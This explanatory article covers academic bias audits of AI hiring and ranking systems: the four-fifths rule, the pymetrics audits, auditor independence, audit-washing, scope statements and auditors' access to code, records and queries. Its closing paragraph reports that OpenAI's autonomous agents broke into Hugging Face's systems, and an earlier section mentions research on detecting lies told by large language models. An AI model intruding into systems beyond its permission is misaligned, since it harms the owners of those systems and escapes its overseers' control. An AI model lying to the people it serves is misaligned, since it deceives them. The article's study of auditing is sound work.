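# Academic Bias Audits of AI Systems: Methods, Independence and Publication

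## What a bias audit is and who carries it out

A bias audit is a documented test, against a stated standard, of whether an AI system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors have tested software that screens job applicants, predicts which defendants will reoffend, chooses advertisements and recognises faces. Much of this work comes from universities. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, including papers about auditing as a practice. Not all of them concern bias, but about a third of the abstracts for audits of particular products and models use the word "bias".

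A bias audit has four parts: a system, a standard, evidence and a reported conclusion. An auditor might take the résumé screener that one bank uses (the system), adopt a limit on the gap between men's and women's success rates (the standard), collect records of who applied and who advanced (the evidence), and tell readers who can act on the answer whether the screener stayed within the limit (the reported conclusion). Birhane and colleagues similarly define AI audits in general as independent assessments of an identified target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. These expectations can range from a loose list of ethical principles to an exact numerical threshold. The target has to be concrete, but auditors can sometimes test a substitute. Auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it.

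Several related exercises lack one or more of these parts. A fairness test that engineers run on their own model while building it is not independent, although an employee can still be an auditor under this definition if they work separately from the team that built the system. A benchmark paper compares models or techniques on a shared dataset, usually without examining a deployed product or holding anyone accountable for the result. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of fairness in the abstract and studies of models that the researchers had trained for the purpose. An impact assessment is broader and more speculative. It describes whom a system might harm and how, often before anyone uses it, and may not measure any outcomes. Assessments and audits overlap, since an auditor can also test a system before release. Practitioners still disagree about which gives better oversight.

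Companies use the word "audit" more freely. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) compared what three hiring software vendors called an AI audit. One had contracted computer scientists to test its engineering process, another had hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and the third had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for offensive language.

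### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognises two forms of discrimination, and an auditor needs to know which one a test can detect. If a company's software for screening warehouse applicants marks people down because they are women, that is disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has substantially unequal results. For example, the software might reject everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The rule does not mention sex, but it will turn away more women if more women than men have taken time off to raise children.

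Developers commonly guard against disparate treatment by keeping race and sex out of a model's inputs. This does little to prevent disparate impact, because other inputs can carry the same information. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, give the example of American banks that used postal codes in lending decisions and so disadvantaged minority applicants without recording their race.

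The usual measure of disparate impact in hiring is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse, and the software advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. If the software had advanced 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which is just high enough to satisfy the rule.

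As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the guidance also requires that the gap be too large to be explained by chance. A result that meets both conditions is called adverse impact. It may be enough to open an investigation, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. The law is also less settled since a 2025 executive order put the whole theory of disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. The order's effect on employment law was still unclear when Bommasani and colleagues wrote.

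### From matched applicants to algorithms

Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, their 2026 lecture slides for a University of Pennsylvania course, trace the practice to the 1940s, when American activists visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development turned such visits into a research method and named it the "audit study". Two testers with matching circumstances but different races would ask about the same flat, and the researchers compared the answers.

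Two people always differ in more than one way, however, so it is hard to attribute a landlord's refusal to race. Written applications avoided this problem. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, varying the name at the top. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to receive a callback. This is a paired test, in which the inputs are alike except for a sign of group membership. It is well suited to detecting disparate treatment but much less useful for detecting disparate impact, since a rule about career gaps would affect two otherwise identical résumés equally.

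By the early 2010s researchers were applying the same idea to software. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when someone searched for a Black-sounding name. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed the "algorithm audit" as a general method and described five designs for it. The researcher can read the code, ask ordinary users what the system showed them, query the system automatically, use software that poses as users, or recruit people to test it.

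The housing researchers had visited many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and had no particular interest in any one of them. An algorithm auditor generally studies a single company's system and names the company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition" and thought companies were unlikely to disclose their code, though they allowed that a firm with nothing to hide might consent to an audit to build trust.

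Several university groups now do this work continuously. Danaé Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania has studied targeted advertising, retail pricing, search engines and social media feeds. In a recent study, which Metaxa describes in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the group asked chatbots about abortion law. Accuracy averaged about 78% across the US states but fell to 44% for North Dakota, where access to abortion is heavily restricted. Christo Wilson's group at Northeastern University tested systems at Google, Uber, Amazon and several job sites before it turned to hiring software. A University of Michigan centre commissioned a general guide to the subject, according to ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*. The guide's eleven writers include Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper.

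### The pymetrics product

One company, pymetrics, did consent, twice. The startup, founded in 2013, sold employers software that screened applicants through online games. At least 50 of an employer's current employees in a given job first played the games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish those employees' play from that of random people in its database. Applicants played the same games, and the model gave each a score between 0 and 1. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and did not recommend those below, though some clients saw finer score bands.

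On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The employer made the final choice, but Bommasani and colleagues reason that, with some 2,400 applications per position, applicants the software did not recommend had little chance of being considered by a human. pymetrics said that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release, and retrained or abandoned any that failed.

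### What each auditor can see

Auditors differ most in their relation to the developer, which determines what they can examine and whom they have to satisfy. Employees have the most access. Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed people who work on AI audits, and none of the auditors employed by the developer reported lacking access to data or technical detail, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect. However, employees depend on the developer, who decides whether anyone outside will read the result. Amazon dropped a résumé-screening tool after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the public learned of it only later, from a reporter.

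A paid firm sees what its contract provides, which may be very little. In its audit for HireVue, a vendor of interview and assessment software, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) read the documentation of a single assessment and interviewed staff and outside stakeholders. It did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. HireVue nonetheless announced that its software's predictions worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reported that HireVue was widely accused of a publicity stunt. HireVue responded that it had made the report available. A consultancy also needs future clients, and companies choose which consultancies to hire.

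A university team under contract can get much more access. When pymetrics paid Northeastern University for the 2020 audit of its model-building process, Wilson and colleagues received source code, internal manuals and the data behind one completed client project. They still had to trust that these materials were genuine, and they watched one of the company's data scientists build and deploy a model partly to check. Brookings judged this audit much more thorough than ORCAA's and thought it relevant that the academics had other sources of income. It is reasonable to suspect that this mattered, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of a university salary from that of a better contract.

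A developer can also give researchers data without hiring them. Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern, received pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. They could see what the software had recommended for real applicants, which the 2020 team had not set out to study, but not how pymetrics had chosen among possible models or what hiring managers did with the recommendations. An unpaid team like this depends on the company's goodwill for data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may make other companies less willing to share.

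An outsider auditing without permission sees only what the system shows to the public or what appears in records and leaks, but can choose the target and the question. Journalists at ProPublica, who had no contract at stake, showed that a commercial risk score wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Such auditors depend on what the law allows. Researchers who collect data in breach of a website's terms have long faced the threat of legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute against computer misuse. A federal court has held that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the statute, but one journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the threat still "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work.

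Researchers label these relations differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues distinguish first-party auditors (employees), second-party auditors (contractors) and third-party auditors (no contract), and put the Northeastern team in the second group. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", which would group the same professors with the company's own staff. Wilson and colleagues rejected both "internal" and "external" and called their work a cooperative audit, meaning one in which outsiders receive privileged access. It is more useful to check what access the auditors had, how the audit was funded and whether they had the right to publish than to rely on the label.

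### Why developers and academics work together

Audits appeal to developers because they offer credibility. Brookings observes that every hiring vendor says its models are unbiased, and an employer shopping for software has little means of telling which claims are true. pymetrics had made fairness a selling point, so a favourable finding from people known for criticising Google and Facebook was more valuable to it than another assurance of its own. Small vendors may also lack the expertise to run such tests themselves.

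Most companies do not see it this way. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed auditors, who ranked unwilling companies and cost as the biggest barriers to their work, and several interviewees said that corporate lawyers would rather not know what an audit might find. Developers who do volunteer are therefore probably more confident of passing than most, so a run of good results from cooperative audits would be weak evidence about vendors who never asked for one.

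Academics agree to cooperative audits mainly because they can't get the material any other way. A researcher who sends out fictitious résumés learns how employers respond but not what part an algorithm played. One who works with a single employer can't follow rejected applicants to the next employer. Testing a model's code doesn't show what happened to the people it scored. The pymetrics records let Bommasani and colleagues follow the same applicants across many employers, which no earlier study of deployed hiring algorithms had done. Wilson and colleagues also hoped their audit would serve as a model for others, since very few cooperative audits had become public.

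When academics audit a company's system, the company can use their reputation in its marketing. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues on the 2020 audit, has eight authors, four from Northeastern and four from pymetrics. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community that had published it objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and its employees had helped to write it.

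## Deciding which claim to test

The worry that hiring software may be biased is reasonable but too vague to test. It does not specify which software to examine, which groups to compare, what counts as unequal treatment or where in the hiring process to look. An auditor has to decide these things before collecting evidence, and the choices largely determine what the audit can find.

The worry about pymetrics was that its models would favor applicants who resembled an employer's existing workforce. If most of the employees whose games trained a model were white men, the model might favor applicants who play the way white men tend to play. The Northeastern team examined how the company built its models and tested the claim that pymetrics released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. The researchers could instead have compared the software's recommendations for real applicants or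 studied the games.

A company's claim is a convenient starting point because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, describes an audit as a check on whether a system works as its maker says it does and whether it has hidden problems that could make it unfair. pymetrics had a detailed written procedure that told staff to calculate every group's selection rate for each position, leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data, compute the impact ratios and test whether the differences could be due to chance. Staff were to check each model at two cut-offs. Applicants above the 50th percentile of scores were "recommended", and those above the 70th were "highly recommended". A model can pass at one cut-off and fail at the other if, for example, men and women are equally likely to reach the top half but far fewer women reach the top 30%.

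The company's claim holds only if several other things are true, and Wilson and colleagues turned these into five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly, and to all the intended groups?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Can a client get a biased model past the check by supplying bad data?
4. Do safeguards stop the company's own staff from releasing a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
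5. Does the way the company prepares its data make the check misleading?

### Reading the code

pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, which are documents in which a data scientist runs code step by step and sees the results. One was the blank template for new projects. The other seven came from completed client projects. Only one of these came with its data, and the team spent most of its time on that one.

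After training a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, and calculated the impact ratios from the results.

The auditors checked whether the code applied the rule correctly by reading it and comparing it with the company's documentation. They found no errors. The code calculated the impact ratio as described for seven groups: men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people.

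They also confirmed that the models did not use race or sex. The training records contained neither, nor any obvious substitute such as a postal code. But the traits that the games measured could still act as a substitute. Men and women differed significantly on 30% to 47% of the 64 traits, depending on the statistical test, so checking outcomes matters more than confirming that race and sex were absent from the records.

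### Trying to defeat the check

Code that handles ordinary data correctly may fail when someone deliberately manipulates the data. The auditors imagined a client that wanted a biased model and would falsify its employees' records to get one. Such a client might submit records from white men only, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people.

The team created manipulated training datasets, including some that over-represented white men, and ran pymetrics's code on them. Sometimes the software found no model that met the four-fifths rule, so there was nothing to release. At other times it found a compliant model despite the skewed data. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks. They found no way to produce a biased model that the code did not flag.

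These attacks used only the records that a client controls. A pymetrics data scientist could also train a model and upload it without running the check, because the software did not prevent this and the live system did not repeat the test. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, where the data scientist recorded each group's pass rate and explained any departure from the template. A second data scientist reviewed the checklist and the notebook before release.

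The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection against mistakes, and noted that anyone who wanted to cheat would now need an accomplice. They based this judgement on the design of the process and did not attempt an insider attack, such as submitting a faulty model to see whether the second reviewer noticed. They therefore could not say how often the reviewers caught errors.

### Testing the missing values

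The last question took the most statistical work. Players sometimes skip a game or abandon it halfway, and pymetrics filled the resulting gaps in their records with the median for all players. This could distort the fairness check. Suppose that Black players leave more gaps than others, and that those who do finish tend to score lower on a trait the model rewards. Filling the gaps with the overall median would raise Black players' apparent scores and make the model look fairer than it would with complete records.

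The auditors had grounds for concern. Black players in the test group tended to have more missing traits, and their pattern of missing traits differed significantly from that of every other racial group. Trait values also differed significantly in 18% to 33% of the comparisons between racial groups.

The team then compared seven ways of filling in missing values, including the median. Of the 10,786 players in the test group, 8,120 had complete records. The team randomly deleted between 10% and 50% of these players' values for each trait, filled them in by each method, and counted the traits whose values now differed significantly from the originals. The median performed worst. The best method was a decision tree, which predicts a missing value from the others through a series of branching rules.

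This simulation was probably easier than the real problem. In the two games that the auditors charted, most players with gaps were missing most or all of the game's traits. Random deletion usually left some traits from the same game, which a good method could use to infer the missing ones. But the ranking of methods mattered less than whether a poor method had changed the result of the fairness check.

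The auditors took the model that pymetrics had chosen for the client and repeated the check with each of the seven methods of filling gaps in the test group's data. The model satisfied the four-fifths rule every time, at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, a range that includes both cut-offs pymetrics used. Filling gaps with the median was inaccurate, but it had not made a failing model appear to pass. The auditors tested only one model for one client, however, and cautioned that their comparison of methods might not hold for other data.

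They also trained new models on data filled in by the other methods. The decision tree method produced the model with the highest impact ratio at the 80th-percentile cut-off, but this model recognised only 68% of the client's successful employees, against 75% for the original. A related method, extra trees, produced a model that was about as fair as the original and recognised 77%. In the later peer-reviewed paper, Wilson and colleagues omit these figures and report only that no alternative outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". The conclusion about the four-fifths rule is the same in both versions, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that very selective employers might have had a fairer, though less accurate, model.

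### What the audit left out

Before the audit, the two sides agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule as the standard, the impact ratio as the measure, the list of seven groups, or the company's decision to test models for bias after training instead of building fairness into the training. They also agreed to leave out combinations of race and sex.

Testing race and sex separately, but not in combination, can hide a large gap. Suppose software screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and recommends 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. It recommends half of each sex and half of each race, so every impact ratio by sex or by race is 1.0. But it recommends white women and Black men at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women.

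pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations, according to the peer-reviewed paper. The difficulty was that US regulators do not require it, and a company that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might face a legal dispute. Brookings recommends that auditors look at such combinations anyway where they can.

Wilson and colleagues left out other matters that fell outside their expertise or the materials they had. As computer scientists, they did not assess whether the games predict job performance. This is a large omission, because a screener that picked applicants at random would recommend every group at about the same rate and could pass a fairness test. They also did not examine four newer number and logic games, the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or its handling of privacy and security. Their conclusions do not extend to customised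 models, for which a client could ask pymetrics to change the groups it tested or replace the four-fifths rule with another criterion. *Data Patching* (2026) lists accuracy, disability and applicant experience among the problems that a formal audit can miss, and the pymetrics audit did not set out to cover any of them.

Part of the conclusion relied on one of these exclusions, the company's yearly checks of its models, which the auditors had not audited. The test group consisted of people who had played the games before. They might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and the auditors could not examine this directly. As some reassurance, pymetrics said that its players came from 191 countries and that an internal study had found almost no relation between people's race or sex and their willingness to disclose it. The auditors also reasoned that, in the yearly checks, the company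 retested each model on its actual applicants and replaced any that failed.

The choice of evidence also limits the result. The company, pymetrics, chose the sample of seven client projects itself. It picked five at random from the previous six months and another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias check. It had more than 600 active projects in the first ten months of 2020. Even an honest random draw of five can miss a common problem. If three in ten projects departed from the standard process, the draw would include none of them about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Auditors can depend less on the company by asking for a full list of projects and drawing the sample themselves.

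Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed good faith, because they thought a company willing to accept so much publicity was probably sincere. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith and to examine what a company gives them for signs of manipulation.

### What "passed" means

Wilson told HR Brew that "overall, they passed the audit", but that the team had not tested whether the software selected people who would be good at the job. The audit found, roughly, that in summer 2020 pymetrics's standard process released only models that met the four-fifths rule for seven groups, as measured on the company's own test group. This finding assumes that staff followed the process and that the materials were genuine.

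An audit of whether the advertised check exists and works is useful to an employer, but it does not show whether the software recommended real applicants from different groups for the employer's jobs at similar rates. Bommasani and colleagues examined records of actual recommendations and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of positions, which can be true even if the check works as advertised.

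A pass also does not show the margin, because models with impact ratios of 0.81 and 1.0 both pass. Brookings noted that the auditors had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models. The auditors' full report charts the lowest ratios for the one client whose data they had, but readers cannot tell how close the models from the other six projects came to failing.

### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or accepted norms. The term follows "greenwashing", in which trivial steps earn a company a reputation for protecting the environment. Narrow audits are especially open to this charge because people remember that a system passed more easily than they remember what the audit excluded.

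HireVue's publicity for ORCAA's audit of a single assessment is often cited as an example. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors software for bias, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. HireVue answered that its press release had stated the audit's limits, and that ORCAA itself had asked to focus on a single use to keep the discussion concrete. If so, the auditor made a defensible choice to limit the scope, and the complaint is better directed at the publicity.

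A more serious version of the charge is that a company can choose a standard it expects to meet. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals, and this one suggested perfect compliance at a time when courts had ruled against several Google services. The pymetrics audit is a mixed case because the four-fifths rule comes from federal guidance, but the auditors tested the company's interpretation of it.

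Even an outside standard may demand too little. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five audit reports from four laboratories with a 2020 US standard. The audits tested software that helps crime laboratories decide whether a suspect contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Only one report claimed compliance and three were older than the standard, but on a permissive reading all five complied. The reports still had serious gaps. An analyst must tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, but two of the audits supplied the true number instead of an analyst's estimate, which left a known source of error out of the test. In another audit, which did use estimates, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed several real contributors.

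Some critics object to more than narrow audits. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that current fairness audits mainly make systems appear legitimate. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that certifies AI auditors, told HR Brew that without independent standards and certified practitioners, reports such as those on pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly argues that auditors without agreed guidance have to devise their own methods, so quality varies.

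Defenders of narrow audits can reply that others can check a precise claim with stated exclusions, whereas a report that calls a product "fair" gives critics nothing definite to disprove. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their audit's success to pymetrics having already documented practices that outsiders could evaluate, and they urge auditors to insist on clear criteria in advance. Stated limits can also protect the people whom a system affects. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases in which courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratory had shown that the software worked, a ground the courts had only because the laboratories had set limits.

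The reply is a good defence of the pymetrics report, since readers can see from its list of exclusions what the auditors did not test. It is less convincing as a defence of the choice of question, because the audit did not examine recommendations for real applicants, where discrimination would do its harm, and disclosing the omission does not make up for it. Exclusions also protect only the readers who see them, so they need to be short enough to accompany the result.

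### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement records, before testing begins, what the auditors will test, what they will leave out and what each possible result will mean. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), from a later audit of pymetrics under New York City's law on hiring software, has separate headings for "Scope & Objective" and "Out of Scope". The German Marshall Fund suggests settling who is conducting an audit, what they are examining, why and how. An auditor can work through these questions in the following order:

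1. Copy out the claim, with the document and date in which the company made it. If the company has made no clear claim, take the standard from law or published guidance.
2. Name the product, the version, the period and the customers. Decide whether customised versions count.
3. List everything that must be true for the claim to hold, and turn each item into a question with a yes-or-no answer.
4. For each question, state what evidence will answer it, who will select that evidence and what result will count as a failure. Avoid verbs such as "address" and "consider". Jin and colleagues found that this kind of wording allowed laboratories to comply with little or no testing.
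5. List the exclusions and give a reason for each, such as an agreement with the company, a lack of expertise or a lack of access. Check whether any planned conclusion depends on an excluded item. If it does, either test that item or state that the conclusion takes it on trust.
6. Write down the remaining assumptions, including any assumption that the company's materials are genuine.
7. Draft the sentence that the company may publish if it passes, with the main exclusions in it.
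8. Agree the statement with the company before testing, and attach it to the contract. In the *Sponsored Research Agreement* between Northeastern and pymetrics, the description of the project is an exhibit that forms part of the contract.

For software that screens warehouse applicants, a short scope statement might read:

> We will test whether version 3 of the screener recommended women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men at each of the employer's two warehouses between January and June. We will use the records of everyone who applied and extract them ourselves. A ratio below 0.8 at either warehouse will count as a failure if the gap is too large to be due to chance. We will not test for differences by race, age or disability, alone or in combination with sex, because the employer does not record them. We will not test whether the applicants whom the screener recommends do the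 job well. If the screener passes, the employer may say: "Auditors found that version 3 met the four-fifths rule for women and men at both warehouses from January to June. They did not test for other forms of bias."

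## Choosing and obtaining access to the system

Once the scope statement specifies what evidence an audit needs, the auditor has to find out who holds it and how to get it. Auditors commonly use four kinds of access, each suited to different questions about bias: reading the code and documents, examining records of real decisions, submitting queries to the system, and observing what it shows to users.

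### Source code and documents

Auditors can read a system's code to check its design, such as which inputs a model receives and whether a fairness check calculates the right ratio. The 2020 review of pymetrics's code settled questions like these. Auditors can learn much less from code about outcomes, which depend on learned weights, settings stored elsewhere and who applies.

Documents are weaker evidence, because the developer writes them and they may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of TikTok's explanations to users for its recommendations. Some test accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on those explanations would have misdescribed how TikTok recommends videos.

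X (formerly Twitter) is a good test of what auditors can learn from code alone. The company published much of the code behind its For You feed in 2023 and updated it substantially in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the release. They were not looking for bias against particular groups, but a bias auditor would face the same obstacles.

The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. They set aside any code that the released pipeline never calls. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the trace led to something X had not published.

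The code shows how the feed generally works. The feed gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops those more than 48 hours old. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each remaining post, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the post its score. The code also shows that in 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 release.

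X did not publish the ranking model or the real values of the 30 weights, which are all set to zero in the public code. The checkmark is still an input to the model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it raises a post's score. X also did not publish the instructions that its language model, Grok, follows when it labels posts as spam or low quality. An auditor might suspect that Grok labels posts in one dialect as spam more often than posts in other dialects. The release contains a filter that removes posts labeled as spam, but it does not show how Grok assigns the label or whether X has switched the filter on.

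Old code was another trap. Files left over from 2023 refer to 36 settings that the release does not define, and Bekavac and Mayer would have counted these as gaps in the current system if they had not checked which code still runs. Even that check covers only the published pipeline, because outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Elon Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantial updates since its first release. (X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which the audit did not cover.)

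A developer can therefore mislead an auditor with genuine code that is incomplete or out of date. If the developer cooperates, the auditor can guard against this by running the same inputs through the reviewed code and the live system and comparing the results. Without cooperation, the auditor can still use the dead ends as a list of things to request. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off.

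### Records of real decisions

To learn whether a warehouse's screener recommended women less often than men, an auditor needs records of its recommendations. These should cover every applicant in the period and give the date, the software version, the result and the applicant's sex. The Stanford-led study of pymetrics used such records. They show what happened, but not why or whether the same person would have had a better result under another name. They also leave out anyone who never applied, perhaps because the advertisement never reached them.

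The simplest way to mislead an auditor is to leave records out. Suppose the screener recommended 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the developer deletes 60 of the 620 rejected women from the file, the women's selection rate rises to 40.4% and the ratio to 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. In 2019 Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara demonstrated a subtler method, in which a dishonest organisation releases a sample of its decisions that looks fair and still resembles the full data closely enough to escape detection. Auditors are better off extracting the whole file themselves and comparing its totals with a source the developer does not control, such as the employer's own count of applicants.

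### Submitting queries

An auditor who can submit queries chooses the inputs, and can therefore change one detail and see how the output changes, as paired tests require. The auditor can also test cases that are rare in real records, such as applicants over 70.

Queries can show how real applicants fared only if the test inputs resemble those applicants. If a screener penalises career gaps, for example, the effect on women will appear only if the invented women have as many gaps as real ones. The developer could also recognise the auditor's account and serve it a less biased version of the model, though this is harder if the auditor uses an ordinary customer's account. It could also answer a question about one applicant with the model's output for another, which is difficult to detect from the outputs.

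### Observing what users see

Personalised services are hard to study from a single account because they show each user something different, usually in private. Researchers can create test accounts or recruit volunteers who share what appears on their screens. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, an early browser plug-in for volunteers that monitored what personalised websites showed them.

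Auditors can establish by observation that two groups see different content. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos. Each pair consisted of a simulated minor and a simulated adult with the same interests. In line with EU law, TikTok did not tailor its formal advertisements to the minors' interests, but it did tailor other commercial videos to them, including promotions that the creators had not disclosed. Because the study used only three pairs, it is better evidence that this tailoring happens than of how often it happens.

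The cause of a disparity usually remains uncertain. If women see fewer advertisements for warehouse jobs, the employer may have aimed them at men, the platform's algorithm may have shown them more often to men, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach women. Volunteers are also rarely typical users, and the platform can treat suspected test accounts differently from ordinary ones.

The data feeds platforms offer researchers are not a safe substitute for observation. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that these data differ from what ordinary users see, and notes that the platforms decide which formats, accounts and past records to include. Platforms can also close the feeds. Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) recounts that X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta shut its transparency tool CrowdTangle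 the next year.

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Developers often refuse to let outsiders see inside a model, so it matters whether an auditor can make up for this with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this by simulation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which showed which of two groups a data point belonged to. The researchers adjusted the training to produce fairness gaps of many sizes, measured as the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

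The "auditor" was another neural network. It learned to estimate the gap from the answers of 1,155 classifiers whose gaps were known, and the researchers then tested it on 253 others. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100 and the size of the auditing network, their measure of compute, from 500 to 200,000 parameters. They also varied the auditor's access to the classifier, from the final prediction alone to all the hidden layers, where the intermediate calculations take place.

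Seeing inside the classifier helped least, reducing the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditing networks of at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs enough of them. For example, if a model approves about half of each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 answers per group and about 2 with 1,000.

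These results assume that the developer answers honestly. In a second experiment, with 1,500 classifiers, the developer sometimes returned the model's output for a different but similar input. Goyal and colleagues scored how well the auditor detected this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the auditor scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and seeing the first added 0.05, so complete access brought the average to only about 0.7. In a third experiment, on lies told by large language models, internal access also mattered most, though detectors trained on one type of lie did much worse on others.

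A real bias audit differs from this simulation in several ways. The researchers trained the auditing network on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, which nobody has for a commercial hiring product. They always gave it the group each input belonged to. They also drew its queries from the same population they used to measure the true gap, so the experiment does not test what happens when invented applicants differ from real ones. The finding about compute is easy to misread, since a network of 200,000 parameters runs on an ordinary laptop. Goyal and colleagues caution that other methods might do better with the same resources. Still, the main result has a simple explanation that should hold for other models. An auditor who wants to measure a gap, and has reason to trust the answers, should negotiate for more queries or records before asking to see the model's internals.

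### Secure environments run by the developer

A developer that will not hand over data may let auditors analyze it in a secure environment, on computers that the developer or a third party controls. Auditors log in remotely or visit in person and take away only the results, often after staff have checked them for personal details. Hospitals and statistics offices have long shared sensitive records this way, usually with names removed.

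The arrangement protects applicants because no copy of their records leaves the building. It can also protect trade secrets, since an auditor can run a model without being able to copy it. Developers have some reason to worry about copying, as Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to reconstruct features of a model and extract its training data.

The developer also gains some control over the audit. It decides how much computing power the auditors get, and an auditor who has time for only 100 queries instead of 10,000 will get a much less precise answer. It may be able to see how the auditors work, because secure environments keep logs. A developer that learns which groups and periods the auditors are comparing can prepare a rebuttal, or quietly fix the cases they happened to test. Other researchers cannot repeat the analysis unless the developer admits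 them too and has kept the same data and software.

A recent investigation unrelated to bias shows how tightly a company can control outside researchers' access. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the research organisation METR sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

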